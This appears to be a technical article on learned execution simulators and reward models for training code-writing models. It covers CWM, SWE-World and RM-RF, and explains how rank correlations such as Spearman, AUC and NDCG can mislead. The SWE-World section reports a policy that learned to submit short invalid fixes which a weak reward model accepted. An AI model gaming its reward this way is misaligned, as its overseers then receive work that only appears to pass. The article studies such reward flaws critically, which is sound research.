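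When a policy supplies its own feedback, its own code is the hardest to judge, because whatever caused a mistake in writing the code could cause another in checking it. The table shows how often three versions of CWM, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted the output of programs CWM had written.

| Version of CWM | CodeContests problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 57.7% | 68.6% |
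| Trained to solve problems and predict outputs | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Trained only to predict outputs | 85.0% | 88.6% |

These figures are for one test at a time. If errors were independent, a simulator that is right 80.2% of the time would get all three outputs of a three-test problem right only 52% of the time. Maimon and colleagues used the simulations to choose among several candidate programs. Despite the errors, this was 2 to 8 points better than a single attempt and nearly as good as choosing by running the same tests. They did not use the predicted outputs as the training reward for solving problems.

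Simulating execution can lower a model's success rate if the model hasn't been trained to do it. When Qwen3-32B simulated its own programs and then revised them, its success rate fell by 10.6 points on one benchmark and 20.1 on the other. The trained simulators also have trouble multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms, which a processor does instantly.

Text also causes errors. In *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026), CWM wrote out every variable after every line and gave the right final answer for 85.0% of the short programs in CruxEval-O and 91.4% of those in HumanEval. Strings made up 46% of the CruxEval-O outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. With five simple operations in a row, CWM made no mistakes on numbers, lists or sets, but got only 25% of the strings right. Rahmani attributes this to how text is split into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens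 depending on their neighbours, so a model searching for a separator may not find it. A reward based on such a simulator would be much less reliable for text processing than for arithmetic on small numbers.

### What simulation costs in tokens

Writing out a simulation is slower than predicting the result in a single forward pass. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports average output lengths for a simpler task, predicting whether a C program will ever stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,370 tokens per program, CWM 1,470 and Qwen3-30B 1,120. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, wrote 200. Simulating each test separately multiplies the token count by the number of tests.

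A full trace gets longer with every step the program takes. Rollout 3 in the worked example counts up from 0 until the square exceeds the input. For an input of 1,000,000, it loops about a thousand times, which takes Python a fraction of a millisecond. With two ten-token trace entries per pass, the trace would be about 20,000 tokens long. Rollout 1 computes the same answer in a few lines. Under Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens, 0.8% of the CruxEval-O traces and 4.1% of the HumanEval traces were too long to finish, even though most of the functions were short. The plain-English explanations can shorten a loop to "this repeats until", but they risk getting the last step wrong.

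*MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning experiments, combines a score with a simulation. The model first writes a single-token label for the type of error, then the rest of the record and the terminal output. The probability of that first token serves as a confidence score. A system that needs only the score could stop after the first token, but the score cannot benefit from any reasoning in the text that would have followed.

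### SWE-World: replacing the whole environment

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replaced not only the final tests but also the commands that a policy runs while it works. Their system has three parts:

- A plain sandbox stores the files and carries out searches and edits. These work without installing the project, and a model that simulated them might invent files.
- A transition model handles commands that run the project's code. It predicts the printed output, the error output and the exit code.
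- A reward model acts as a virtual test runner. When the policy submits its patch, this model reasons about the tests, writes a report of which ones pass, and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them do.

Sun and colleagues trained both models from the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, on 26,000 command outputs and 21,000 test results recorded in real containers. They also gave a larger model the true results and had it write reasoning that led to them, as if it hadn't seen them. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 examples, training on this reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

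The final 32B and 72B reward models agreed with the real tests on 75.4% and 77.0% of patches, respectively. GLM-4.7, a general model with a careful prompt and no special training, reached 76.8%. The published precision and recall imply that about 55% of these patches were correct, so always predicting a pass would have scored about 55%. They also imply that the 32B model accepted about 26% of the incorrect patches.

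Training used the 32B model with four rollouts per problem. If the model's errors were independent, all four rewards for a problem would be right only about a third of the time (0.754⁴ ≈ 0.32).

The transition model's mistakes also reduced the number of tasks an agent could solve. The agent MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real command output, 60.2% with output from the 72B transition model, and 55.2% with output from the 32B one.

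Even so, the final patches from policies trained in this environment did well on real tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 52.0% after supervised training, to 55.0% after reinforcement learning, and to 68.2% when the reward model was used to select one of eight attempts.

Most of the first jump comes from imitating stronger models. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 worked on tasks inside SWE-World, and the policy learned from the 5,700 runs that the reward model accepted. The 6.2% also comes from a different agent framework, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A fairer comparison shows that the simulation was good enough for collecting examples to imitate. Training on the SWE-World runs gave 52.2%, compared with 51.4% for the same number of runs collected in real containers.

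Reinforcement learning added only three points, and the comparison with real containers does not cover that stage. A second run used a reward model that had not learned to reason. After about 20 steps, the policy began to submit short, invalid fixes that the reward model accepted.

### What the 68.2% means

The prompts for both of SWE-World's predictors include the reference patch, and the reward model's prompt also includes the tests. The policy gets neither. This is reasonable during training, where the reference patch is available and real execution would use the tests too. It would be a serious problem if the reward model also had the reference patch when choosing among attempts on the benchmark.

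Sun and colleagues' description indicates that the reward model received the reference patch and the tests when it scored attempts for selection. The system queries the model three times for each of the eight attempts and averages the results. The scoring formula uses the same input as in training, which includes the patch and the tests, and the paper describes no other version for selection. The instructions published with the code, RUCAIBox's *SWE-World* (2026), also include steps for extracting "reward contexts" from the attempts and scoring them with the same model.

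The 68.2% therefore measures how often a judge that has the reference patch can find a working patch among eight. A new bug has no reference patch, so the figure does not measure how well the system would do in use. Two older predictors reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same task by scoring the record of the policy's work. Access to the reference patch may explain much of SWE-World's lead over them.

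Simulated error messages could have given the policy hints that raised the selection experiment's single-attempt result of 55.0%. The attempts used command output from the transition model, whose prompt also contains the reference patch. Any such help was probably modest, because MiniMax-M2.1 did worse with simulated output than with real output.

*SWE-Master* (2026) used SWE-World to choose among eight attempts by other policies. One policy's score rose from 57.8% to 70.2% and another's from 61.4% to 70.8%. The gap between them shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6, so the final scores depend heavily on the judge and its input. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that two predictors with nearly identical selection results can produce very different policies when used in training.

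Because SWE-World needs a reference patch, its training tasks are also limited to bugs that someone has already fixed and written tests for, but it can use these even if the project no longer builds. Sun and colleagues collected 16,550 such bugs from 3,763 repositories and included them in the tasks for supervised training. For reinforcement learning, they used only three older collections, all with working containers.

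## What does a rank correlation with real runs show, and what can it hide?

To decide whether to trust a predictor, researchers run the programs it has scored and compare its ranking with the ranking from the real results. They often measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A high value can mislead because it can come entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help GRPO. The value also depends on the share of programs that pass.

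### Five programs, six measures

Suppose the policy writes five programs for one problem with ten tests.

| Program | Tests passed | Real rank | Predicted score | Predicted rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n = 5 programs and no ties:

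Spearman = 1 − 6 × 4 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24 / 120 = 0.80

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Five programs make ten pairs, and the predictor orders eight of them correctly and two (A and B, D and E) incorrectly, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. Tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same ranking, so a tau of 0.60 in one paper isn't necessarily worse than a Spearman correlation of 0.80 in another.

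AUC requires labels with only two values, such as pass and fail. Program A is the only one that passes every test. The reward model scores it above three of the four others, so the AUC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the program the predictor scores highest is the best one or, with pass/fail labels, a correct one. Here the predictor picks B, which counts as a miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) adds a measure called recovery, which is how much of the possible gain over a random choice the predictor achieves. A random program passes six tests on average and the best one passes ten, a possible gain of four. B passes eight, a gain of two, so recovery is 50%.

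NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more weight to the top of the list. It divides each program's value by the base-2 logarithm of (position + 1), adds these up, and divides by the total for the ideal order. With the share of tests passed as the value, this ranking scores 1.97 / 2.05 = 0.96, even though the wrong program is on top. The worst possible ranking, which reverses the ideal order, would still score 0.72.

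Spearman, Kendall's tau and AUC are the relevant measures for GRPO because they count all the pairs, and GRPO gives every rollout an advantage. For best-of-N selection, top-1 accuracy or recovery is enough. NDCG suits a filter that runs the few highest-ranked programs in the sandbox.

In *SWE-RM*, two predictors performed almost equally well when used for selection. They raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 and 4.5 points, a gap of one problem in 500. But their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the policy trained with the higher-AUC predictor improved steadily, while training with the other collapsed. AUC may not fully explain this, since the higher-AUC predictor was also about three times better calibrated.

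Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, found a similar difference when they used the measures as rewards. They trained a model to rank its own programs and rewarded it for ordering pairs correctly, for NDCG, or only for putting a correct program first. Training on pairs or NDCG also raised the model's success rate at writing programs in a single attempt to about 68%. When the model was rewarded only for putting a correct program first, that rate stayed at 65–66%, although its rankings were about as good.

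### How pooling misleads

All of these measures can compare attempts at one problem or programs from many problems at once, and the choice makes a large difference. In this example, three problems have three solutions each, and the predictor ranks the problems correctly but reverses the order of the solutions within each.

| Problem | Share of tests passed | Predicted scores | Real ranks, lowest first | Predicted ranks |
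|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Medium | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Hard | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each problem contributes 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 to the sum of squared differences, so the pooled Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 24 / 720 = 0.80. But within each of the three problems, the correlation is −1. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO should give the three solutions to the easy problem advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With this predictor, GRPO gives them +1.22, 0 and −1.22 instead, so training makes the worst solution more likely.

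Pooling can also make a good predictor look bad. If the predictor ordered the solutions correctly within every group but scored those for the hard problem highest and those for the easy one lowest, the pooled Spearman would be −0.80, yet GRPO would still push every solution's probability in the right direction. Predictors trained only on pairs of attempts at the same problem can easily develop such offsets between problems.

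Landesberg measured the effect of pooling on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 (a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks). When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and recovery was 21.0%.

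Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. From these shares it is possible to split the pooled correlation into two parts:

pooled = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The second part is 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, so the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had good responses. Even a judge that exactly reversed the order within every group would have had a pooled correlation of about +0.19. These responses were from conversations, but programming problems also vary a lot in difficulty, as in Nous Research's training set.

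The AUC in *SWE-RM* is also pooled, across 16,000 attempts, 32 at each of 500 problems. At most one in 500 of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt can come from the same problem. GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem, so almost all the pairs behind the AUC are ones it never compares. *SWE-RM* argues in an appendix that 1 − AUC is the share of pairs that push the policy in the wrong direction. For GRPO, that would be reasonable for a within-prompt AUC, but it doesn't apply to the pooled one.

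A pooled coefficient higher than the coefficient for every subset is another warning sign. Bruches and colleagues report 0.74 overall for RM-RF but no more than 0.6 for any one programming language.

### When the order between problems matters

A filter that chooses programs from a pool covering many problems needs scores that are comparable between problems, which within-prompt measures don't check.

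Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on chatbot responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. They selected the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change the order of responses within any prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six reward models in their main comparison.

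In one training experiment, a model trained with each prompt's average rating left out of the loss ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better than one trained with the averages (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower. A team that wants to use a model both as a reward for GRPO and as a filter therefore needs to report how well it ranks responses to the same prompt and how well it selects from the pool.

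### Pass/fail labels lower the ceiling

When the real results are only pass or fail, a predictor can rank every correct program above every incorrect one and still have a Spearman below 1. In the worked example from the first section, the scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 put both correct programs above both incorrect ones. The AUC is 1, but Spearman is 0.89 because programs with the same label get different scores.

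To derive the exact relation, let p be the pass rate, the share of programs that pass. We assume many programs and no tied scores, and replace each score with the share of programs that score lower.

- A passing program outscores, on average, half of the passing programs and a share of the failing ones equal to the AUC. Its average position is p / 2 + (1 − p) × AUC.
- A failing program outscores half of the failing programs and a share 1 − AUC of the passing ones. Its average position is (1 − p) / 2 + p × (1 − AUC).
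- The difference between the two averages is AUC − 1/2, whatever the pass rate.

The correlation between any quantity and a label of 0 or 1 is the difference between the two group averages, times the standard deviation of the label, divided by the standard deviation of the quantity. The label's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Positions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 1/√12. Therefore:

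Spearman = (AUC − 1/2) × √(p(1 − p)) × √12 = (2 AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

(For a small group of n programs, the result has to be multiplied by n / √(n² − 1), which is why four programs can reach 0.89.)

| AUC | Spearman if 50% pass | Spearman if 20% pass | Spearman if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

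A Spearman of 0.69 can thus come from a good predictor on a set where half the programs pass or from a perfect one on a set where only a fifth pass. Coefficients from datasets with different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable. Spearman can also change during a single training run. If the policy's pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, Spearman rises from 0.30 to 0.69 even though the predictor's AUC stays at 0.9.

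Kendall's tau has the same weakness. Without a correction for ties, the formula in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) works out to tau = 2p(1 − p) × (2 AUC − 1), so tau can't exceed 0.5. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) proposes an alternative, the coefficient of monotone association, which equals the AUC when the labels are pass or fail, and (Spearman + 1) / 2 when neither the scores nor the results contain ties. It always reaches 1 for a perfect predictor, so it is a better choice for a paper that reports pass/fail results next to run times.

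The formula can also be used to check published numbers. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a predictor alongside the policy and report its AUC as 72.8% and its Spearman as 0.71 in the same row of a table. With untied scores, an AUC of 72.8% allows a Spearman of at most about 0.39. The Spearman values for the other three predictors in the table also exceed their limits. The two columns probably measure different things, because three of the four AUCs are identical to those in another table, where they measure how well each system selects generated tests. The Spearman of 0.71 may still be correct, but the AUC is not evidence for it.

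### Perfect order, wrong advantage

Ranks also omit how far apart the scores are, which GRPO uses to compute advantages. Suppose the predictor gives the four rollouts in the worked example scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25. The two correct programs, rollouts 1 and 3, still rank highest, so the AUC is 1 and Spearman is 0.89, as before. The average score is 0.41, and the advantages become +1.72, −0.75, −0.40 and −0.57. Because rollout 3 scores below the average, training now makes it less likely, even though it is correct and the ranking has no mistakes.

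*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a measure that would reveal this. The paper examines how many criteria a judge can skip when scoring answers against a list without changing training much. It computes the GRPO advantages from the full list and from part of it, correlates the two within each rollout group, and averages over the groups. The same calculation works for predicted and real rewards. Because GRPO only shifts and rescales the rewards in a group, the correlation for each prompt is the Pearson correlation between its predicted and real rewards. In the worked example, the average is 0.93 for the original scores and 0.66 for the new ones.

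The within-prompt correlation with pass/fail results is undefined for groups in which every program passes or every program fails, and these groups can be the majority. In a training run of *PreciseCoder* (2026), which teaches a model to fix bugs, all six attempts passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%, so only the remaining 35% can contribute to the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 on those mixed groups would not show how much noise the policy would receive from small score differences in the other 65%.

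### Small groups and tied scores

A single rollout group is too small to show much. With six programs, the Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. With four, even a perfect ranking doesn't pass, because a perfect or completely reversed ranking occurs by chance one time in 12, or about 8% of the time.

Averaging over prompts solves this problem. If the scores are unrelated to the results, the Spearman correlation for a group of eight varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 / √7 = 0.38. The average over 100 such groups has a standard deviation of only 0.038, so an average of 0.2 would be clear evidence of some ability to rank.

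The precision of a rank correlation depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of programs. Programs written for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and if a predictor gets the problem itself wrong, it may score all of them incorrectly. Landesberg therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts with replacement 1,000 times. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 had a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. With 50 prompts instead of 5,000, the interval would be about ten times as wide and include zero.

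Spearman correlation usually gives tied programs the average of the ranks they occupy, so two programs tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. The formula above uses these averaged ranks. Another version equals the average coefficient over all the ways of breaking the ties, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains. Its maximum for pass/fail labels is 0.75 instead of 0.87, so two papers can report different coefficients for the same data.

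Ties are common when a language model writes its score as a round number, and best-of-N selection must choose at random when the top responses tie. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of the pairs were tied. It chose the better response in 67.6% of the pairs that were not tied, but counting each tie as half correct reduces this to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Landesberg showed the model two responses together and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Those pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier for both methods.

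### Errors in the real results

Random errors in the labels lower the correlation that even a perfect predictor can reach. If reliability is the share of variance in the labels that is not error:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much noise in human ratings lowers the correlation for a score that describes tasks at work. Four people rated the tasks, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.788, so even a perfect score would have correlated with it at only about 0.89. The actual score correlated at 0.806, which implies a correlation of about 0.91 with error-free ratings.

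For programs, the errors come from the tests. Suppose that one in five passing patches is wrong, roughly the share that the stronger SWE-ABS tests rejected, and that every failing patch is wrong too. A perfect judge of correctness would then rank four fifths of the passing patches above all the failing ones, but it would do no better than chance at ranking the other fifth above them. Its AUC would be 0.8 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.90. If half of the patches pass, its Spearman would be 0.69, compared with 0.87 if the tests made no errors.

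A predictor trained on results from the same weak tests could reach an AUC above 0.90 by also ranking those wrong patches highly, which would make it worse at predicting correctness. The square-root formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes the errors are random. Running stronger tests on a sample of the programs would show whether the AUC falls.

Tests can also have wrong expected outputs, as *ACES* (2026) points out for tests written by language models, or may not run at all. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) withholds its results on code because an audit found that the function containing the HumanEval tests was defined but never called, so any program that loaded without an error passed. A correlation with such labels would measure how well a predictor spots syntax errors.

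### What to state in a validation report

A made-up but adequate statement might read: "For each of 1,000 problems, we scored eight programs generated by the starting policy. Overall, 38% of the programs passed every test, and 420 problems had some programs that passed and some that failed. The average AUC within those 420 problems was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.83, calculated by resampling problems."

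It specifies the unit ranked, here a complete program. In other work the unit may be a patch, a single test or the whole record of an attempt, and the Cao and He table shows how confusing results can be when the unit is unclear. It also specifies that comparisons stay within a problem. Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.879 for CodeScaler, based on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, but it is unclear from that description whether both solutions belong to the same problem.

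Readers need the pass rate to interpret almost every measure except the AUC. CodeScaler's highest-scored program in a rollout group was correct 79.8% of the time, which would be impressive if a random program were correct 30% of the time, but much less so at 70%. Jiao and colleagues kept only groups of four with mixed results, and the mix they describe implies that a random choice would be correct about 60% of the time.

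NDCG also depends on which programs are being ranked. For one of their models, Jiao and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points in "judgment quality". The trained judge gained 3.6 points when it ranked the original model's programs. The other 2.6 points came from having the same judge rank the trained model's programs, which were correct more often.

Finally, the statement includes which model wrote the programs. In *SWE-RM*, one predictor's AUC on the same 500 problems ranged from 0.748 to 0.783 depending on which of three models made the attempts. The predictor's scores were later used to train a fourth model. Zhu and colleagues came closer to actual use by measuring CodeScaler on rollouts recorded while a policy was training. A policy changes as it learns, so a figure measured at its first step may not hold for the programs it writes a few hundred steps later.

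## How well did a predictor of unit-test quality match real runs?

RM-RF, the predictor of unit-test quality that Bruches and colleagues published in January 2026, matched real runs only loosely. After training, it judged new tests better than untrained models did, but it was less accurate on tests written by newer models. The published rank correlations with real runs, 0.74 overall, probably measure how well it ranks six test-writing models against each other. If so, they don't show whether it can rank tests for the same file, which is what GRPO needs.

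### Three answers about one test

RM-RF takes a source file, its existing test file and one new test, formatted like an addition in a code diff. It outputs three predictions: whether the new test is correct (the enlarged suite compiles and runs), whether it raises coverage, and whether it raises the mutation kill rate.

In the first section's example, a suite with the inputs 6 and −5 covers every line of `next_perfect_square` and kills three of the four mutants. A new test with input 0 passes, adds no coverage and kills the last mutant, so the right answers are yes, no and yes. A new test with input 36 passes but adds no coverage and kills no more mutants, so the answers are yes, no and no. A test that expects the wrong value for input 0 fails, and all three answers are no.

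Older tools for predicting mutation-testing results make a prediction for each mutant. *WITNESS* (2025) describes an early one that predicted whether a whole test suite would kill a given mutant, and later ones, such as Seshat and MutationBERT, that predict whether each test would kill each mutant. The later tools' predictions show which mutants a new test would be the first to kill. RM-RF isn't given the mutants and predicts only whether the kill rate will rise, so nobody can check its prediction against a particular mutant.

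### How the samples got their labels

Bruches and colleagues collected 22,285 samples from open-source projects in Java, Python and Go. (The group sizes they list add up to 16 fewer.)

| Group | Samples | Where the new test comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 3,303 | Written by developers |
| Human, broken | 4,349 | Written by developers, then damaged on purpose by language models |
| Generated, correct | 11,543 | Written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
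| Generated, not correct | 1,486 | Written by the same model, with errors |
| No existing tests | 396 | Human or generated, in an otherwise empty test file |
| Validation | 1,192 | From projects that do not appear in the training groups |

Qwen2.5-Coder wrote several tests at a time for each source file. To label each test individually, the researchers made a copy of the test file for each new test and removed the other new tests from it. They ran each copy and measured coverage and kill rate before and after adding the test.

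The deliberate damage included syntax errors, invalid calls, missing dependencies, redundant logic and tests that checked nothing. Damaged tests outnumbered the generator's own failures by about three to one, but a policy in training would make mistakes more like the generator's.

Bruches and colleagues trained each model on two versions of the labels. In the binary version, all three answers are yes or no. In the numeric version, the model gives the change in coverage and kill rate in percentage points, and the researchers score any number above zero as a yes. They also tried reversing the questions, so that yes meant a fall in coverage or kill rate, and got about the same results.

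### F1 on the validation set

The researchers report accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the predictor finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7B parameters.

| Model | Correct | Coverage rises | Kill rate rises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
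| 7B, untrained | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 14B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7B, trained on binary targets | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 7B, trained on numeric targets | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

After training, the model's average was 0.10 higher than before and 0.07 higher than the best untrained model's. Most of the gain was in predicting coverage. The weakest result was for the mutation kill rate, where a good prediction would save the most time.

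A trained 1.5B model averaged 0.65, ahead of the trained 14B and 22B models at 0.63. This doesn't show that small models are better at the task, because Bruches and colleagues updated all the weights of the small models but trained the large ones with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

Whether an F1 of 0.69 is good depends on how the score is weighted. Bruches and colleagues weighted the yes and no cases by label frequency, which could mean giving more weight to either the common answer or the rare one. Suppose 80 of 100 tests are correct and a predictor calls all of them correct. If the common answer counts for more, the predictor scores 0.71, slightly better than RM-RF did on correctness. If the weights make both answers count equally, it scores 0.33. The published comparison doesn't include a predictor that always gives the same answer, so it is hard to say how much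 better RM-RF is than one.

### Tests by newer models

The researchers ran a harder check on a holdout set of tests written by six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists RM-RF's F1 for each language, with the binary version first and the numeric version second.

| Language | Correct | Coverage rises | Kill rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
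| Java | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Python | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

The binary version's nine scores average 0.58, compared with 0.69 on the validation set. The numeric version fell less, from 0.68 to 0.62, and did better than the binary version on every score except the kill rate in Java. Numeric labels contain more information, because a test that adds 20 points of coverage and one that adds 0.1 get the same binary label.

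The drop could have two causes. The tests came from models whose tests were not in RM-RF's training data, and the source files were newer, with their latest commits in 2025 or later (2024 for Java). The published results don't separate the two. If the unfamiliar models are the main cause, the same problem would arise in reinforcement learning, because the policy's tests would differ from Qwen2.5-Coder's from the start and change during training.

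### Which errors it misses

RM-RF was worst at spotting missing dependencies and duplicated entities, such as two functions with the same name. It was better at spotting undefined names, wrong constructors and invalid calls.

The difference probably comes from what RM-RF's prompt contains. A call with too many arguments is often visible in the source file and the new test. Whether a package is installed depends on the project's environment, which is not in the prompt. The prompt may also omit the code that a new test duplicates. Go compiles the test files of a package together, so a new helper function can clash with one in a test file outside the prompt. A larger model would have the same gap unless its prompt contained more of the project.

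Correctness was hardest to judge for the generator's own failed tests. Mistakes a model makes by accident may be less obvious than mistakes it makes on request. This seems more likely than the explanation Bruches and colleagues suggest, that no model had seen that code before, because the generator's correct tests were just as new.

### What did the rank correlations rank?

Bruches and colleagues report Spearman correlations between RM-RF's predictions and the results of real runs of 0.4 for Go, 0.6 for Java, 0.6 for Python and 0.74 overall. They conclude that RM-RF "preserves relative ranking among test cases by quality", but they don't state which items they ranked. The released code doesn't show this either, since the repository's description lists data, prompts and example scripts for training and inference, but no script for rank correlations.

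Another table in the paper compares the share of tests that proved useful when run with the share that RM-RF predicted would be useful, for each of the six test-writing models. A test counts as useful if it is correct and raises coverage or kill rate.

| Test-writing model | Go, real / predicted | Java, real / predicted | Python, real / predicted | Overall, real / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
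| GPT-5 | 67% / 41% | 7% / 27% | 19% / 28% | 36% / 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% / 40% | 2% / 18% | 20% / 24% | 30% / 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52% / 34% | 2% / 13% | 18% / 26% | 30% / 27% |
| Devstral-small | 21% / 29% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 7% | 10% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 19% / 25% | 1% / 6% | 5% / 19% | 9% / 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17% / 41% | 1% / 14% | 4% / 22% | 8% / 27% |

In Go, the real ranks are 1 to 6. The predicted ranks, in the same order, are 1.5, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1.5, with GPT-5 and Gemini tied for first. The squared differences add up to 24.5, and the Spearman correlation is 0.29 with the usual correction for ties.

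The published shares are rounded, so some of the ties may not exist in the original data. If GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Gemini in the Go predictions, the Spearman correlation rises to 0.43. The last column below shows the possible correlations if the unrounded shares break every tie.

| | Reported | Recomputed from rounded shares | Possible without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.14 or 0.43 |
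| Java | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| Python | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.60 or 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.49 to 0.77 |

The values for all three languages are consistent with a ranking of six models, and those for Java and Python can come out at exactly 0.60. The overall value of 0.74 isn't consistent with such a ranking, because six untied items can give 0.71 or 0.77 but nothing in between, and keeping some of the ties doesn't produce 0.74 either. Treating each model in each language as a separate item, 18 in all, gives 0.86.

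The paper's NDCG values don't fit the table well either. If each model's value is its real share of useful tests, the table gives 0.99 for Java and 0.98 for Python, but Bruches and colleagues report 0.91 and 0.89. They may have defined the values differently or ranked something else for that measure.

The reported correlations fit a ranking of individual tests by usefulness even less well. In Java, no model had more than 7% useful tests, so by the formula in the previous section, even a perfect predictor with untied scores could reach a Spearman correlation of only √(3 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 0.44. If RM-RF instead outputs only yes or no, and outputs yes for 27% of the tests as it did for GPT-5, the limit is 0.45. The reported 0.6 is above both limits. The correlations for the three languages were therefore most likely computed across the six models, but the overall 0.74 remains unexplained.

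### What follows if it is six models

With only six models, a Spearman correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant, and none of the four recomputed values does. A single model can also change the result a lot. In Go, removing Gemini raises the correlation from 0.29 to 1, because RM-RF ranks the other five models in the right order.

A more serious problem is that averages over many tests can rank models correctly even if the individual predictions are nearly worthless. Suppose a predictor labels 55% of useful tests and 45% of useless ones as useful. Its AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. If 10%, 30% and 50% of three models' tests are useful, the predictor will label 46%, 48% and 50% of them as useful on average. With enough tests per model, these averages will put the models in the correct order, giving a Spearman correlation of 1.

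GRPO can't average this way because it gives each test its own advantage. All the tests in a group come from the same policy and are for the same source file. A predictor that rated everything in GPT-5's style highly would rank the six models well but give every test in a group about the same score.

The labelled data would allow a better check, because the pipeline produced several new tests for the same file. A team that retrained RM-RF with the published scripts could compute a correlation within each file and average the results.

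### The right order at the wrong level

In Java, RM-RF correctly ranked GPT-5 first, but it predicted that 27% of GPT-5's tests were useful when the real share was 7%. Even if that 27% included every useful test, a filter that relied on RM-RF would send nearly three useless tests to the sandbox for every useful one (20% to 7%). That could still be better than running every test.

RM-RF would do more harm as a reward. Suppose a policy as good as GPT-5 writes eight Java tests for each file, and each test has an independent 7% chance of being useful. About 44% of the groups then contain a useful test. If RM-RF approves 27% of tests at random, 92% of groups contain one that it approves. In at least 48% of groups, GRPO would therefore reward some tests over others even though none was useful. If the tests were executed instead, every test in those groups would get a reward of zero, and the groups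 would have no effect on training.

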